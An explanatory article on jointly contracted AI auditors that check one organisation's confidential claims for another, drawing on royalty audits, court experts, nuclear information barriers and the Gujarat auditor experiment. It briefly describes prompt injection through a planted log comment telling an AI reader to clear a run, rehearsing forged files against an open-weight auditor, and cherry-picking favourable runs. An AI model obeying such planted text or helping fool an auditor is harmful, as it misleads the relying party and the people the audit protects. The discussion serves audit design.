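# AI Auditors Hired Jointly by Two Organisations to Check Confidential Claims

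## What is a jointly contracted AI auditor, and what problem does it address?

A jointly contracted AI auditor is an AI model, together with its tools and the people who operate it, that two organisations hire to check a claim one of them makes to the other. The organisation making the claim gives the auditor access to its confidential data, and the other organisation sees only the auditor's answers to questions that both sides agreed on beforehand. Developers have built prototypes of parts of this system, but no mature service appears to exist, so most of the evidence about how it would work comes from human auditing, economic theory and tests of AI models on related tasks.

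The disclosing organisation, or A, makes the claim and opens its data to the auditor. The relying organisation, or B, will act on the result. An attestation is a claim from A to B that the auditor's report backs.

In an invented example, an AI developer, A, has handled patient records for a hospital group, B, under a service contract. A now tells B that it used none of those records to train a model in the past year. If this is true, A should be able to support it, because it has a record of each of its 40,000 training runs, showing which data went in, which code processed them, and who started the run and when. B wants the claim checked because a breach would involve its patients. A does not want to hand over its training records because together they show the history of how it builds its products, including failed experiments. The claim is also hard to prove because no single training record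 could establish it, though one showing a patient file in a training set would refute it.

### Why A cannot simply show B the records

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls these obstacles the copy problem and the bundling problem. The copy problem is that once A shares a piece of information, nothing technical stops the recipient from using it for something else, and A can only threaten sanctions afterwards. The bundling problem follows from it. A would happily reveal one fact, but can only make it credible by revealing other facts too. For example, someone who cuts the date of birth out of her driver's licence and shows only that piece at a bar hides her address, but she will not get in. In the hospital case, B wants a yes or a no, but the context that would make the answer believable is 40,000 confidential files.

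Traditionally, a third party looks at everything and reports only the fact in question. Trask and colleagues object that this only moves the difficulty, because someone must now oversee the third party, who knows all of A's secrets. They call this the recursive oversight problem. Using a machine as the auditor might ease it. Discussing agreements between companies and between states, Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that human inspectors learn more than the inspection requires and remember it, whereas both sides can read every byte of a computer program in advance and design it to retain nothing. That argument is strongest for ordinary code. If the auditor is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and run, both sides can examine it too, but nobody can tell from the parameters how it will judge a particular file.

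A human auditor would also struggle with the volume of records. At ten minutes a record, going through A's files once would take more than 6,600 hours.

### The disclosure paradox and a model of its solution

Economists have studied A's problem in the market for inventions since Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) and slightly earlier work by Richard Nelson. A buyer cannot value an idea without seeing it, and once the buyer has seen it, the inventor has nothing left to sell. Disclosure cannot be undone, so cautious inventors disclose nothing, and deals that would have benefited both sides never happen.

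*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models this paradox as a game. A seller holds an invention worth ω, a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. On her own she can realise a fraction α of that worth. A buyer will not invest without seeing the invention, but he can take whatever portion she shows him without paying. So she shows nothing and keeps αω, and he gets zero. In the paper's solution, each side delegates the bargaining to a program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents even its owner should be unable to read or alter. The seller's program shows the invention to the buyer's program, and the two bargain over a price. If they agree, the TEE releases the invention to the buyer and the money to the seller; if they do not, it deletes the session. Because a failed negotiation no longer gives the invention away,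 the seller does best to disclose everything. If the programs split the gain from trade evenly, she ends up with a share of (1 + α)/2 of the invention's worth. An inventor who could have realised half the value alone gets three quarters, and the buyer gets one quarter instead of nothing.

The result requires programs that can judge the invention and that serve their principals, and hardware whose operators gain more by keeping it secure than by breaking it. The last condition limits how valuable a secret the hardware can protect. Suppose the parties split a secret worth *ω* among several hardware providers, so that *k* of them must collude to steal it. If *p* is the chance that the collusion is discovered and *C* is the penalty, collusion does not pay as long as (1 − *p*) · *ω*/*k* ≤ *p* · *C*, so the secret is safe up to a value of *k* · *p* · *C*/(1 − *p*). For five providers of whom three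 must collude, Stephenson and colleagues put *p* at about 4.4 per cent and *C* at 7.5 billion dollars, which gives a ceiling of roughly one billion dollars. They call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", so this figure is only a rough estimate. If the secret is worth more than the ceiling, the seller discloses only as much of it as the hardware can protect.

Applied to an audit, the model gives A a reason to open its files but gives B no reason to believe what is in them. In the NDAI game, the seller gains nothing by hiding part of the invention, because that lowers her price, and she cannot show more than she has. But a disclosing organisation with a damaging record gains by leaving it out or forging a clean one. Stephenson and colleagues can also tolerate fairly error-prone programs, because the buyer's budget limits how much he can overpay. In an audit, no such limit applies to the harm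 B suffers from a false clearance, in which the auditor reports that a false claim holds. A false alarm, in which the auditor reports that a true claim fails, mainly harms A.

### Forethought's sketch, step by step

The design comes from *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* by Forethought, a research group focused on the transition to advanced AI. Forethought calls the idea "confidential monitoring and verification" and describes it in less than a page. The piece is part of a series that Cotton-Barratt introduced in *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026).

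A and B begin by jointly contracting the auditor and specifying the questions it has to answer. Both sides sign a document, called the plan, that covers the questions, model, instructions, data and permitted outputs. In the hospital case, the central question might be whether any training run in the past twelve months used a record that came from B.

The auditor then reviews all of A's data. Where something looks important and seems to be missing, it makes a request, which is a demand that A produce a record, a system connection or an explanation. For example, if several run records mention a dataset of clinical notes that appears in none of A's inventories, the auditor requests the dataset. Requests let the auditor look beyond the files A has prepared. Forethought suggests that the auditor might build a "Bayesian knowledge graph", a network of hypotheses in which each new piece of evidence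 raises or lowers the probability of the claims it bears on. It also suggests that the auditor might actively probe the data instead of waiting for documents.

The auditor then issues a report in two parts. The first gives its conclusions on the agreed questions, and the second, the access statement, covers what it saw, what A refused to show it and whether it found signs of interference. Interference could include prompt injection, in which someone places text in the data to make the model reading it follow their instructions. For example, someone might add a comment to a log file telling any AI reader to treat the run as cleared. The access statement matters as much as the conclusions, because "No patient records found" is much weaker evidence if A withheld 9,000 of the 40,000 files than if the auditor reviewed them all.

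Both A and B receive the report, and the operator deletes A's data from the auditor's servers. Deletion solves the copy problem, but if B comes to doubt the result a year later, nobody can repeat the audit unless A still has the same files. B would have to take A's word that they are the same. It would help if A handed over a commitment early. A commitment is a digital fingerprint of a record, and it exposes any later change to the record without revealing its contents.

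Forethought's report is fairly detailed compared with those in similar proposals. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes a regulator who wants to know whether a business stores passwords unencrypted. The regulator and the business agree on a model, a prompt and an output template, and the system can output only YES or NO. This is an output limit, a rule, enforced by ordinary code, that caps what may leave the audit. It protects the business very well but leaves no room for an access statement, so the regulator cannot tell whether a NO followed a thorough look or a poor one.

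### The wider aim: structured transparency

Trask and colleagues call the general goal structured transparency. A system has it to the extent that it enforces standards, fixed in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. A secret ballot is an old example, since the public learns the count and nobody learns who voted for whom. So is a sniffer dog, whose handler learns that a suitcase holds no explosives and nothing else about it. (Forethought uses the same phrase for a neighbouring proposal, in which citizens check the claims of public institutions. Both proposals count as structured transparency in the broader sense that Forethought takes from Eric Drexler.)

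The definition breaks down into five components, which are useful for seeing what a joint audit has to get right:

- Input privacy: whoever runs the computation cannot see A's records. In the basic version of Forethought's sketch A's data sit on the auditor's servers, so A has to trust the operator.
- Output privacy: B cannot work backwards from the report to the contents of the records.
- Input verification: B can be confident that the records really are A's.
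- Output verification: B can be confident that the agreed auditor carried out the agreed analysis.
- Flow governance: neither side can change the rules alone.

Privacy and verification are in tension, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. If A conceals something from B, B needs some other reason to accept it. For a claim like the hospital one, input verification looks like the weakest point, because secure hardware can process a forged log just as correctly as a real one.

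### How feasible its proposers think it is

Forethought is not optimistic about the near term. It lists this technology last of six, ordered roughly by how achievable they are with present tools, because the really useful versions may need very high reliability of certain types. In its discussion of the public-oversight proposal, it notes that an institution that manipulates the data it deposits, perhaps with AI, is much harder to check than one that is merely inconsistent, and that confidential monitoring would have to handle the harder case. It also doubts that commercial demand will fund the development, since the upfront cost may be large and many of the benefits would go to people other than the buyer.

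It calls the first uses it proposes "low-confidence guesses". A party to a lawsuit could show that legal privilege protects every document it withheld during discovery, when each side must hand relevant material to the other. A company could prove to investors that it is viable without disclosing detailed accounts. A manufacturer could demonstrate that it sources its products ethically without naming its suppliers. These are sensible places to begin because people already pay human professionals to do similar work. The lawsuit is an easier case than the manufacturer, because the withheld documents are a defined set that an auditor could read in full, whereas an auditor could not establish the conditions in a supplier's factory from the manufacturer's files alone.

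Rinberg, Penchas and a collaborator, in *Auditor in a box*, released an open-source prototype that runs an open-weight model inside a TEE. Both parties sign a plan and send in their private data in encrypted form, and each receives the output assigned to it. To know that nobody has swapped the program, they rely on a hardware attestation, a statement signed by the chip that identifies the code running in the TEE. One question the prototype is meant to help answer, whether an AI developer used particular personal data in training, is very close to the hospital example. The prototype runs sample plans from beginning to end, but its developers say that it is not ready for regular use. It is also narrower than Forethought's auditor, because the parties settle the inputs when they write the plan, so the model works on what it receives and does not look for what is missing. Harack reports a related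 demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. The demonstration supports the claim that two parties can protect their data from each other during a computation, but it provides no evidence on whether an AI model can investigate a reluctant organisation.

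Forethought warns that confidential coordination tools could help price-fixers, crime rings and people planning a coup. This risk applies to joint AI auditors in particular, because members of a cartel promise each other to keep prices up but cannot check each other's books. A joint auditor could check for them.

### How it differs from its neighbours

Most audits today have one client. A company can hire an auditor to examine its own files and show the result to whomever it likes, or a customer can insist on sending its own auditor. In a joint contract, the two sides choose the auditor and word the questions together, and both receive the report, so neither can suppress it.

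An audit by an AI differs from an audit of an AI system, though the hospital example could confuse the two because A is an AI developer. In an audit of an AI system, outside evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities or bias. Harack notes that developers generally give these evaluators only "black box" access, meaning they can question the model and read its responses but cannot inspect its training data or parameters. In the hospital case, an AI auditor examines A's business records and need not examine A's models.

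A non-disclosure agreement would let B read the records in return for a promise not to misuse them. Stephenson and colleagues point out that enforcing such a promise requires the injured party to discover the misuse, gather evidence and go to court. In principle, that party would also have to monitor every possible use of what it disclosed. They cite a study of 1,600 start-ups by Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), which found that many funding relationships never form because the entrepreneur fears imitation. An AI auditor prevents B from misusing the records in the first place, because B never receives them. The parties still need a contract to make somebody liable if the auditor's operator leaks the records.

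In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed the problem of two millionaires who want to learn which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Cryptographers have since shown that parties who distrust each other can in principle compute any function of their private inputs and learn only the result, using a technique called secure multi-party computation. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of two companies that want to know how many customer age groups they both target. Each company writes its targets as a row of ones and zeros, so a company targeting the first two of five groups writes 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. A circuit compares the rows position by position and counts the matches. One company encrypts the circuit together with its own row. The other obtains the keys that fit its row, without revealing the row, and runs the encrypted circuit. The first company then supplies the key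 that decrypts the total.

No intermediary sees anything, and the privacy rests on mathematical proof. But someone must write the question as a circuit, and the computation needed grows with the circuit's size. "Does any identifier on B's patient list appear in A's list of training files?" can be written this way. "Did A train on B's records?" can't, because A might have stripped the names, summarised or translated the notes, or bought the records back inside a broker's dataset, and no one can list all the variants beforehand.

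Stephenson and colleagues describe a related problem with schemes in which a seller proves selected properties of a secret object. A buyer who thinks he is getting a forklift may ask for proof that the object can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel. Even if the proof is sound, the object could be an elephant, because the buyer did not know what else to ask. An auditor that can see the object avoids this problem, which is the main argument for letting a model read the files.

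In exchange, A and B give up certainty. Shumailov and colleagues concede that their guarantees are heuristic and weaker than cryptographic ones, partly because ordinary language does not map precisely onto a mathematical function. They also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model since superseded several times, on a question that can be stated formally: whether any two neighbours in a network coloured with three colours share a colour. It was right only 35 per cent of the time over a thousand random networks, but did better when it wrote a program to do the check. The model is too old for its score to be informative about current systems, but the result suggests a sensible division of labour. In the hospital audit, ordinary code or a cryptographic protocol could match the patient identifiers, and the model could examine the files where a match would not show.

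## How do human auditors handle the same problem, and does it matter who hires them?

Accountants, expert witnesses and weapons inspectors all check claims on behalf of people who may be unable to see or judge the evidence. None works under the kind of contract Forethought describes, but each has had to solve part of the problem. Their experience is also the best evidence on whether it matters who hires the auditor, because nobody seems to have tested this with AI auditors.

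### Royalty audits

A company that sells a product under someone else's patent (the licensee, A) usually pays the patent's owner (the licensor, B) a share of the sales. The licensor has only the licensee's word for what those sales were. The licensee's ledgers would let the licensor check, but they would also show who the customers are and what they pay. Many licence contracts therefore let the licensor send in an accountant. According to *Royalty Audits* (2021), a guide from the accounting firm EisnerAmper, the accountant examines the licensee's confidential records in detail but gives the licensor only a summary.

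Law Insider, an online library of contract language, reproduces a clause from a contract between two medical-device companies, Asthmatx and Broncus, in *Common use of Audit Rights Clause in Contracts*. The accountant owes a duty of confidentiality to Asthmatx, the company under audit, and may "disclose to Broncus only" the accuracy of Asthmatx's reported sales and royalty payments. Broncus learns whether the payments were correct and the size of any error, but nothing about individual customers.

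The licensor usually hires the auditor. Fulcrum Inquiry (2013), another accounting firm, quotes a short clause it sometimes sees, which lets the licensor, at its own expense, "nominate an independent certified public accountant satisfactory to Licensee". So B chooses and pays, and A can object. Fulcrum Inquiry complains that such a clause leaves out how the accountant will do the work, what information the licensee must supply and what happens if the licensee has misreported.

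The parties can negotiate how much the accountant may pass on. In a University of California licence that Law Insider also reproduces, the auditors may disclose both their findings and the evidence behind them, and may keep one copy of the supporting records until the parties have resolved any dispute. This gives the university evidence to use if the licensee contests the result, but it gives the licensee less privacy. The law firm Reed Smith (2017) advises the parties to consider whether the audited company may see and correct an independent auditor's draft before it is sent. The company would probably catch some honest mistakes and some secrets that should not have been in the draft, but it would also get a private opportunity to pressure the auditor.

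A narrow scope can also prevent an auditor from seeing relevant evidence. In a contract between a developer and a publisher, which appears in Law Insider's *Common use of Royalty Payments Clause in Contracts*, the developer's accountant may examine only records that specifically report sales of the product. This protects the publisher from a search through unrelated records. But if the publisher had booked some of those sales under another heading, the accountant would have no right to open the ledger that contains them. The equivalent in the hospital example would be an auditor who could read only the training records that A had already labelled as containing patient data.

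### The single joint expert

English civil courts can make two opponents share one expert. If both sides in a lawsuit want expert evidence on what caused an injury, for example, the judge may direct that a single joint expert give it, under rule 35.7 of the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, the section of the Civil Procedure Rules on experts. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 35* sets the aim of using one expert per issue wherever possible. If the parties cannot agree on whom to use, the judge can pick someone from a list they have prepared or set another way of choosing.

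Either party may then instruct the expert, but it must send the other a copy of the instructions at the same time (rule 35.8). Unless the judge orders otherwise, each party is liable for the expert's whole fee, so neither can leave the expert underpaid by refusing its half. Before the work begins, the judge can also cap the fee and make the parties pay it into court. The report must give the substance of every material instruction, including spoken ones. Each party may put written questions to the expert once, within 28 days and only to clarify the report, unless the judge or the other party agrees to more. The answers become part of the report.

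A and B could include most of this in the plan they sign. If each side sees every instruction, B can't secretly ask the auditor to look for trade secrets, and A can't explain away an awkward record without B knowing. If the auditor is paid in advance, its fee doesn't depend on its conclusion.

The judge is much harder to replace. Under rule 35.3, the expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the people who pay, but a private auditor has no court to help. According to the law firm Stewarts, an expert can also ask the court for directions when the parties give conflicting instructions and cannot resolve them. In a joint audit, A might claim that a request falls outside the agreed questions, and B might disagree. Unless the contract names an arbitrator, the auditor would have to rule on the limits of its own authority, and the losing side would have a reason to reject the report.

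The procedure also does not protect A's confidentiality. Part 35 has no provision that lets the expert keep one party's papers from the other, and rule 35.9 lets the judge order a party to write down and hand over information that the other can't reasonably get. A joint audit would need an auditor who takes instructions from both parties, like the English expert, and has a duty of silence, like the royalty accountant.

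### Information barriers

Nuclear inspectors face a more severe version of the secrecy problem. Suppose a state promises to dismantle a warhead and shows inspectors a sealed container that it says holds the warhead's plutonium. The inspectors cannot look inside, because they might learn how the weapon works. If they came from a state without nuclear weapons, that would put both governments in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They can instead use an information barrier, a device that takes a measurement, compares it with a criterion fixed in advance and shows only a pass or a fail. It is probably the closest existing equivalent to an output limit.

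In 2007, Britain and Norway began building a device together to check whether a container holds the material declared. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), the two countries' paper on the project, describes a germanium detector that picks up gamma rays from the container and an electronic unit that records their energies and uses software to compare them with the declared material. The unit shows a green light if the material is there and a red light if it is absent or there is too little of it, then deletes everything it has recorded. Each country built a prototype from the joint design, and both worked in a mock dismantlement in Norway in June 2009. To avoid the risk of revealing real secrets, the countries swapped roles for the test, with Norway playing the nuclear-weapon state and Britain the inspectors, and used a cobalt-60 source in place of plutonium.

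A coloured light is easy to fake, and the people who see it have nothing else to check it against. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, because the full gamma-ray spectrum would reveal the material's composition, and a hidden memory chip or transmitter could carry that data out of the building. The inspectors must be sure that the light reflects a real measurement, because a host with an empty container could pass the inspection with a lamp that always turns green. These needs tend to conflict. If the inspectors bring their own device, the host can't tell what it stores, and if the host supplies it, the inspectors can't tell whether it measures anything.

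The two governments' main answer was to design the equipment jointly, using ordinary commercial components that are easy to inspect for changes. Before a measurement, the inspectors can ask the host to replace any module and then examine that module thoroughly, so a host that rigged one would risk having it chosen. They can also inspect modules after use, except for the data-processing module, presumably because it has handled the secret measurement. The 2009 exercise did not test all of these safeguards, because the host supplied all the equipment used inside the dismantlement facility and the inspectors did not authenticate it.

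Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) covers the project through its tests on real plutonium. The newer device checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold, without revealing the ratio. The researchers measured samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tested the device again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. They also wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in low-level assembly code, to find out which would be easier for an inspector to verify. After eight years of work, they still described the device as a research tool that would be difficult to use in practice. This is a discouraging precedent for AI auditors, because the device makes only one numerical comparison and an AI auditor would be far harder to inspect.

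The same paper distinguishes trust, which concerns another party's intentions, from confidence, which concerns one's own ability to notice if that party does something else. Norway and the United Kingdom want verification to produce high confidence however little trust there is. A 2010 exercise showed how easily confidence can fail even when both sides mean well. The host withheld its building plans and would not discuss how its container was made, so the inspectors left with an incomplete understanding of the site and could not judge whether someone might fool the detector. A green light from the detector would therefore have been weak evidence, which is why a joint audit needs an access statement.

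The parties can also disagree about who gets to test the equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* summarises a review by two Los Alamos scientists of an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011. The monitors expected to authenticate equipment without explaining themselves. The hosts expected an equal part in the process, because a badly handled check could make an honest host appear to have failed. When the monitors refused, the hosts began to doubt their sincerity. In a joint audit, A would also fear a false alarm, so the plan should give both A and B the right to test the auditor.

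### Who should choose the auditor and pay?

The best evidence comes from a field experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, no audit firm could keep the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any auditor who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

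The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put about half of them, at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves returned without warning to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The paper calls these visits backchecks.
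- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also ran backchecks at plants under the old rules, which showed how badly the old system worked. For particulates from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants were over the legal limit, while the backchecks showed that 59 per cent were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the backcheck readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit, the equivalent of a false clearance in a joint audit.

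The new rules cut false clearances by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors moving into the reformed half of the market. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top one per cent of readings, though they give reasons to think the extreme readings are genuine.

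Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Honest reports changed what plants did when the regulator was likely to act on them. B therefore needs to agree with A beforehand what will happen after a bad report.

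The experiment can't show which of the changes caused the results, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though this comparison over time is weaker evidence than the experiment's randomised comparison. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. If no one checks the readings, a plant can cancel the effect of a generous fee with a bribe. Backchecks achieve little if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to find work, and assigning auditors at random can't help if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. They warn that the results might weaken over a period longer than their two years, for instance if backcheckers began to collude with auditors.

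Credit rating agencies appear to have had the same problem as the auditors in Gujarat. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled loans into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. According to Scholl's opinion piece, *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, a bank whose security failed to get the top grade would take it to a more compliant agency. The agencies had government approval, but any penalty for bad ratings was years away, and refusing the business would have lost them customers at once. Some research supports the general point. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia (2011) that compared the ratings given to the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

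Scholl, writing about private auditors of AI systems, notes the objection that random assignment removes the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods. The Gujarat bonus partly addresses this objection, because auditors who can't compete for clients can still compete on accuracy if someone has an independent way to measure it.

### Does joint hiring solve the problem?

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly. Royalty audits look like an exception, since the licensor nominates and pays the auditor. But this may only reverse the bias, because an accountant who hopes for more work from the licensor has a reason to find a shortfall. It is also expensive for the licensor. The University of California's auditors recommended that licensees with large sales, for example over five million dollars a year, conduct and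 pay for independent audits themselves. That would save the university money, but it would also recreate the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

A joint contract falls between the two. It stops A from picking a lenient auditor on its own and B from picking a hostile one. However, the Gujarat result does not transfer directly, because the plants there had no say in the choice of auditor, whereas each side of a joint contract has a veto. The vetoes might balance if both sides knew the auditors' records equally well, but often one side will know more. Suppose that A sells to sixty hospital groups and goes through an audit with each, while each group hires an auditor only once every few years. A will soon learn which auditors cause trouble. An auditor that annoys A could lose sixty contracts, while one that annoys a hospital group loses one customer. The auditor therefore has a reason to favour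 A, which will need auditors again sooner. If B were a national health service that audited all its suppliers, the auditor would have the same reason to favour B.

A and B could reduce this pressure by combining the English and Gujarat rules. They would agree on a list of acceptable auditors, have someone draw one by lot, and pay a fixed fee into a neutral account before the work starts. A second auditor would repeat part of the work without notice.

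Backchecks would be more awkward in a joint audit than they were in Gujarat. An engineer who samples a chimney learns little that a plant needs to hide, but a second auditor of A's training records sees as many secrets as the first. The engineer could also measure the smoke directly, whereas the second auditor would usually be reading the same files from the same source, so it could expose a lazy or lenient colleague but, like the first auditor, could not detect a good forgery.

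Joint hiring does not protect people outside the contract. In Gujarat the auditors reported to a regulator, whose job was to protect everyone who lived near the plants. In the hospital example, the patients have the most to lose but are not a party to the contract. B might even prefer not to find out about a breach, because it would then have to tell the patients and explain why it had chosen A. If both A and B would be content with a reassuring answer, their joint control of the auditor does not protect anyone.

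Governments seem to recognise this in other industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, and found that public bodies did more of the auditing where the possible harm to third parties was high, the information sensitive, the risks uncertain and compliance costly to verify. In aviation, public bodies play a large part in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies oversee them. The study did not measure which regimes work best, so it does not show that governments chose well. In their own project, Britain and Norway similarly thought that other countries would probably have more confidence in a process developed by many nations than in a strictly bilateral one. For a claim like the hospital one,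 A and B could let a patients' body or a regulator approve the questions and receive the result.

### What changes when the auditor is software

No experiment like the Gujarat one exists for AI auditors, so the comparison has to proceed by reasoning from the human cases.

The most obvious difference between human and AI auditors is cost. Gujarat's auditors cut corners because their fees were low and each honest measurement reduced their profit. Reading one more file costs much less with an AI auditor than with an accountant, so skipping it saves less. An operator on a fixed fee can still save money by running a cheaper model or reading only a sample of the files, so the plan should name the model and state how much of the data it must read. Backchecks also become cheaper. Gujarat could afford to repeat a fifth of the readings, but A and B might be able to repeat the whole audit.

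Advance notice of an audit gives the audited side time to prepare. A typical clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Recordkeeping; Audit Clause in Contracts* allows one inspection a year after at least 15 days' warning. In Gujarat, plants knew the date of each audit visit in advance and could have turned up their pollution controls for the day. An AI auditor with a standing connection to A's systems could check them every week without notice, and A would find it much harder to keep false records consistent for a year than to prepare for a single visit.

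Human inspectors remember what they see, as Harack points out, and this matters particularly for an accountant, who may be working for the licensee's competitor next month. An operator can wipe an AI auditor's memory as the information barrier wipes its measurements, but A still needs some proof that the operator has done so and that no copy survives elsewhere, which is the same assurance the nuclear hosts wanted.

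The effect of identical copies is more mixed. Before they sign, both sides can use invented files to test the exact auditor they are going to use, as Britain and Norway did when they tested their prototypes under an agreed programme. Nobody can do that with a human expert, who may be tired or distracted on the day. But if all the candidates are copies of one model, choosing one by lot achieves nothing, because they share the same biases. A backcheck by a second copy could reveal that someone had swapped the program or altered the result, but it would probably miss any mistake the model tends to make. Separate institutions did the Gujarat backchecks, and the nearest equivalent would be a different model, preferably from a different developer.

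Copies also let A rehearse. If the auditor is an open-weight model, A can run it privately on doctored versions of its files until one passes. A factory manager could never have practised on the engineer in this way. A and B could restore some of the uncertainty by approving several models and picking one at random only after A has handed over commitments to its records and can no longer change them. A could still rehearse against every model on the list, but to be sure of passing, it would need a version that fooled all of them.

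Replacing human auditors with a model leaves the commercial incentives in place. A model earns no fee and has no licence to lose, so any bonus or threat of disqualification has to apply to the operator, who writes the tools, maintains the system and wants the next contract. The operator also has more room for abuse than a human auditor in one respect, because a model may answer differently when it reads the same files twice. An operator that wanted to please A could run the audit five times and submit the most favourable result, without having to invent readings as Gujarat's auditors did. The plan should fix the number of runs in advance and require the operator to deliver all the results.

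## What must the two organisations agree first, and what does the law add?

A told the hospital group that it had used none of the group's patient records to train a model in the past year. An auditor cannot check that claim yet, because "records", "train" and "year" each have more than one reasonable meaning. A and B need to agree on the meanings in the plan, before the auditor opens any files. If they wait until the auditor finds something, A will argue for whichever meaning makes its claim true.

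### From a claim to answerable questions

The period is the easiest part to agree. A training run can last for weeks, so a run that began before the start date may have read patient files after it. A and B could therefore cover every run active at any time between, say, 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026.

Defining a breach is harder. Suppose A's engineers removed names and dates of birth from B's clinical notes, then used the notes to fine-tune a model (train an existing model further on a small set of specialised examples). A might honestly believe that de-identified notes are no longer patient records and that fine-tuning is not what B meant by training a model. B would probably disagree on both points.

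The two sides could choose a narrow definition, under which A commits a breach only if it trains a new model on records that identify patients. Or they could choose a wide one, which covers any use of B's records, or of anything derived from them, to set a model's parameters or to choose between models. The choice changes the result in three of these five cases:

| What A did | Narrow definition | Wide definition |
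|---|---|---|
| Trained a new model on the original notes | Breach | Breach |
| Removed the names and fine-tuned an existing model | No breach | Breach |
| Had a model write invented notes based on the real ones, then trained on those | No breach | Breach |
| Tried ten versions of a model on the notes and kept the best | No breach | Breach |
| Tested a finished model on the notes and changed nothing | No breach | No breach |

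B will usually prefer the wide definition, but it makes the audit harder. To apply the narrow one, the auditor mostly looks for identifiable patients in training files. To apply the wide one, it has to follow B's data through every copy, summary and translation. With the wide definition, the hospital claim becomes four questions:

1. Did any run active in the period use a file that came from B, whether or not A had edited it?
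2. Did any of those runs use material that a person or a program had made from B's files, such as summaries or invented notes?
3. Did A use B's files, or material made from them, to choose between versions of a model?
4. Did any of those runs use a dataset whose origin the auditor could not trace?

A yes to any of the first three questions refutes A's claim. Without the fourth question, an auditor could find a dataset from a broker, with no record of where the broker got it, answer no to the other three, and leave B with a false impression.

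Vague wording can make an AI auditor's answers unstable. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype auditor that answers questions about private software, tested on the published code of 21 computer science papers. An AI agent acting for the relying organisation splits each broad question into narrower ones, and the auditor reads the code and replies true, false, unsure or error. Rowstron ran the audit once with the right paper attached and once with a wrong one. With the wrong paper, the system correctly answered every time that the code did not match it. Three of the questions concerned only the code, such as whether an average programmer would consider it production quality. The choice of paper should not have affected those answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. Rowstron judged that most of these were borderline cases, and some of the changes may be ordinary variation between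 runs. A question about whether A had "adequate safeguards" would probably be just as unstable.

The system could also be too literal. When asked whether a Python codebase would compile, it replied that Python is interpreted, not compiled. A and B can find some of these problems by trying their questions on made-up files before they sign.

### Error rates, access and refusals

Those trials would also show how often the auditor makes mistakes, and the parties need to agree on how many they will accept. Even a small error rate matters in the hospital case, because a single flagged run makes the answer to the first question yes. If the auditor wrongly flags one innocent run in a thousand, it will flag about 40 of A's 40,000 runs, and an honest A will practically never pass. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent, assuming the mistakes are independent, the auditor could wrongly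 flag no more than about one run in 780,000. A first reading can't be expected to be that accurate, so the plan should provide for a second, closer check of each flagged run before the auditor answers the question.

How readily the auditor should report a breach depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a false clearance would cost B 19 million dollars and a false alarm would cost A one million, the expected total cost is lowest if the auditor reports a breach whenever the probability of one exceeds 5 per cent. A would bear most of the false alarms under that rule, so it might ask for a higher price or a right of appeal. *Auditor in a box* makes the related argument that the parties can accept an auditor that leans towards false alarms if A has a good way to clear itself after a mistake.

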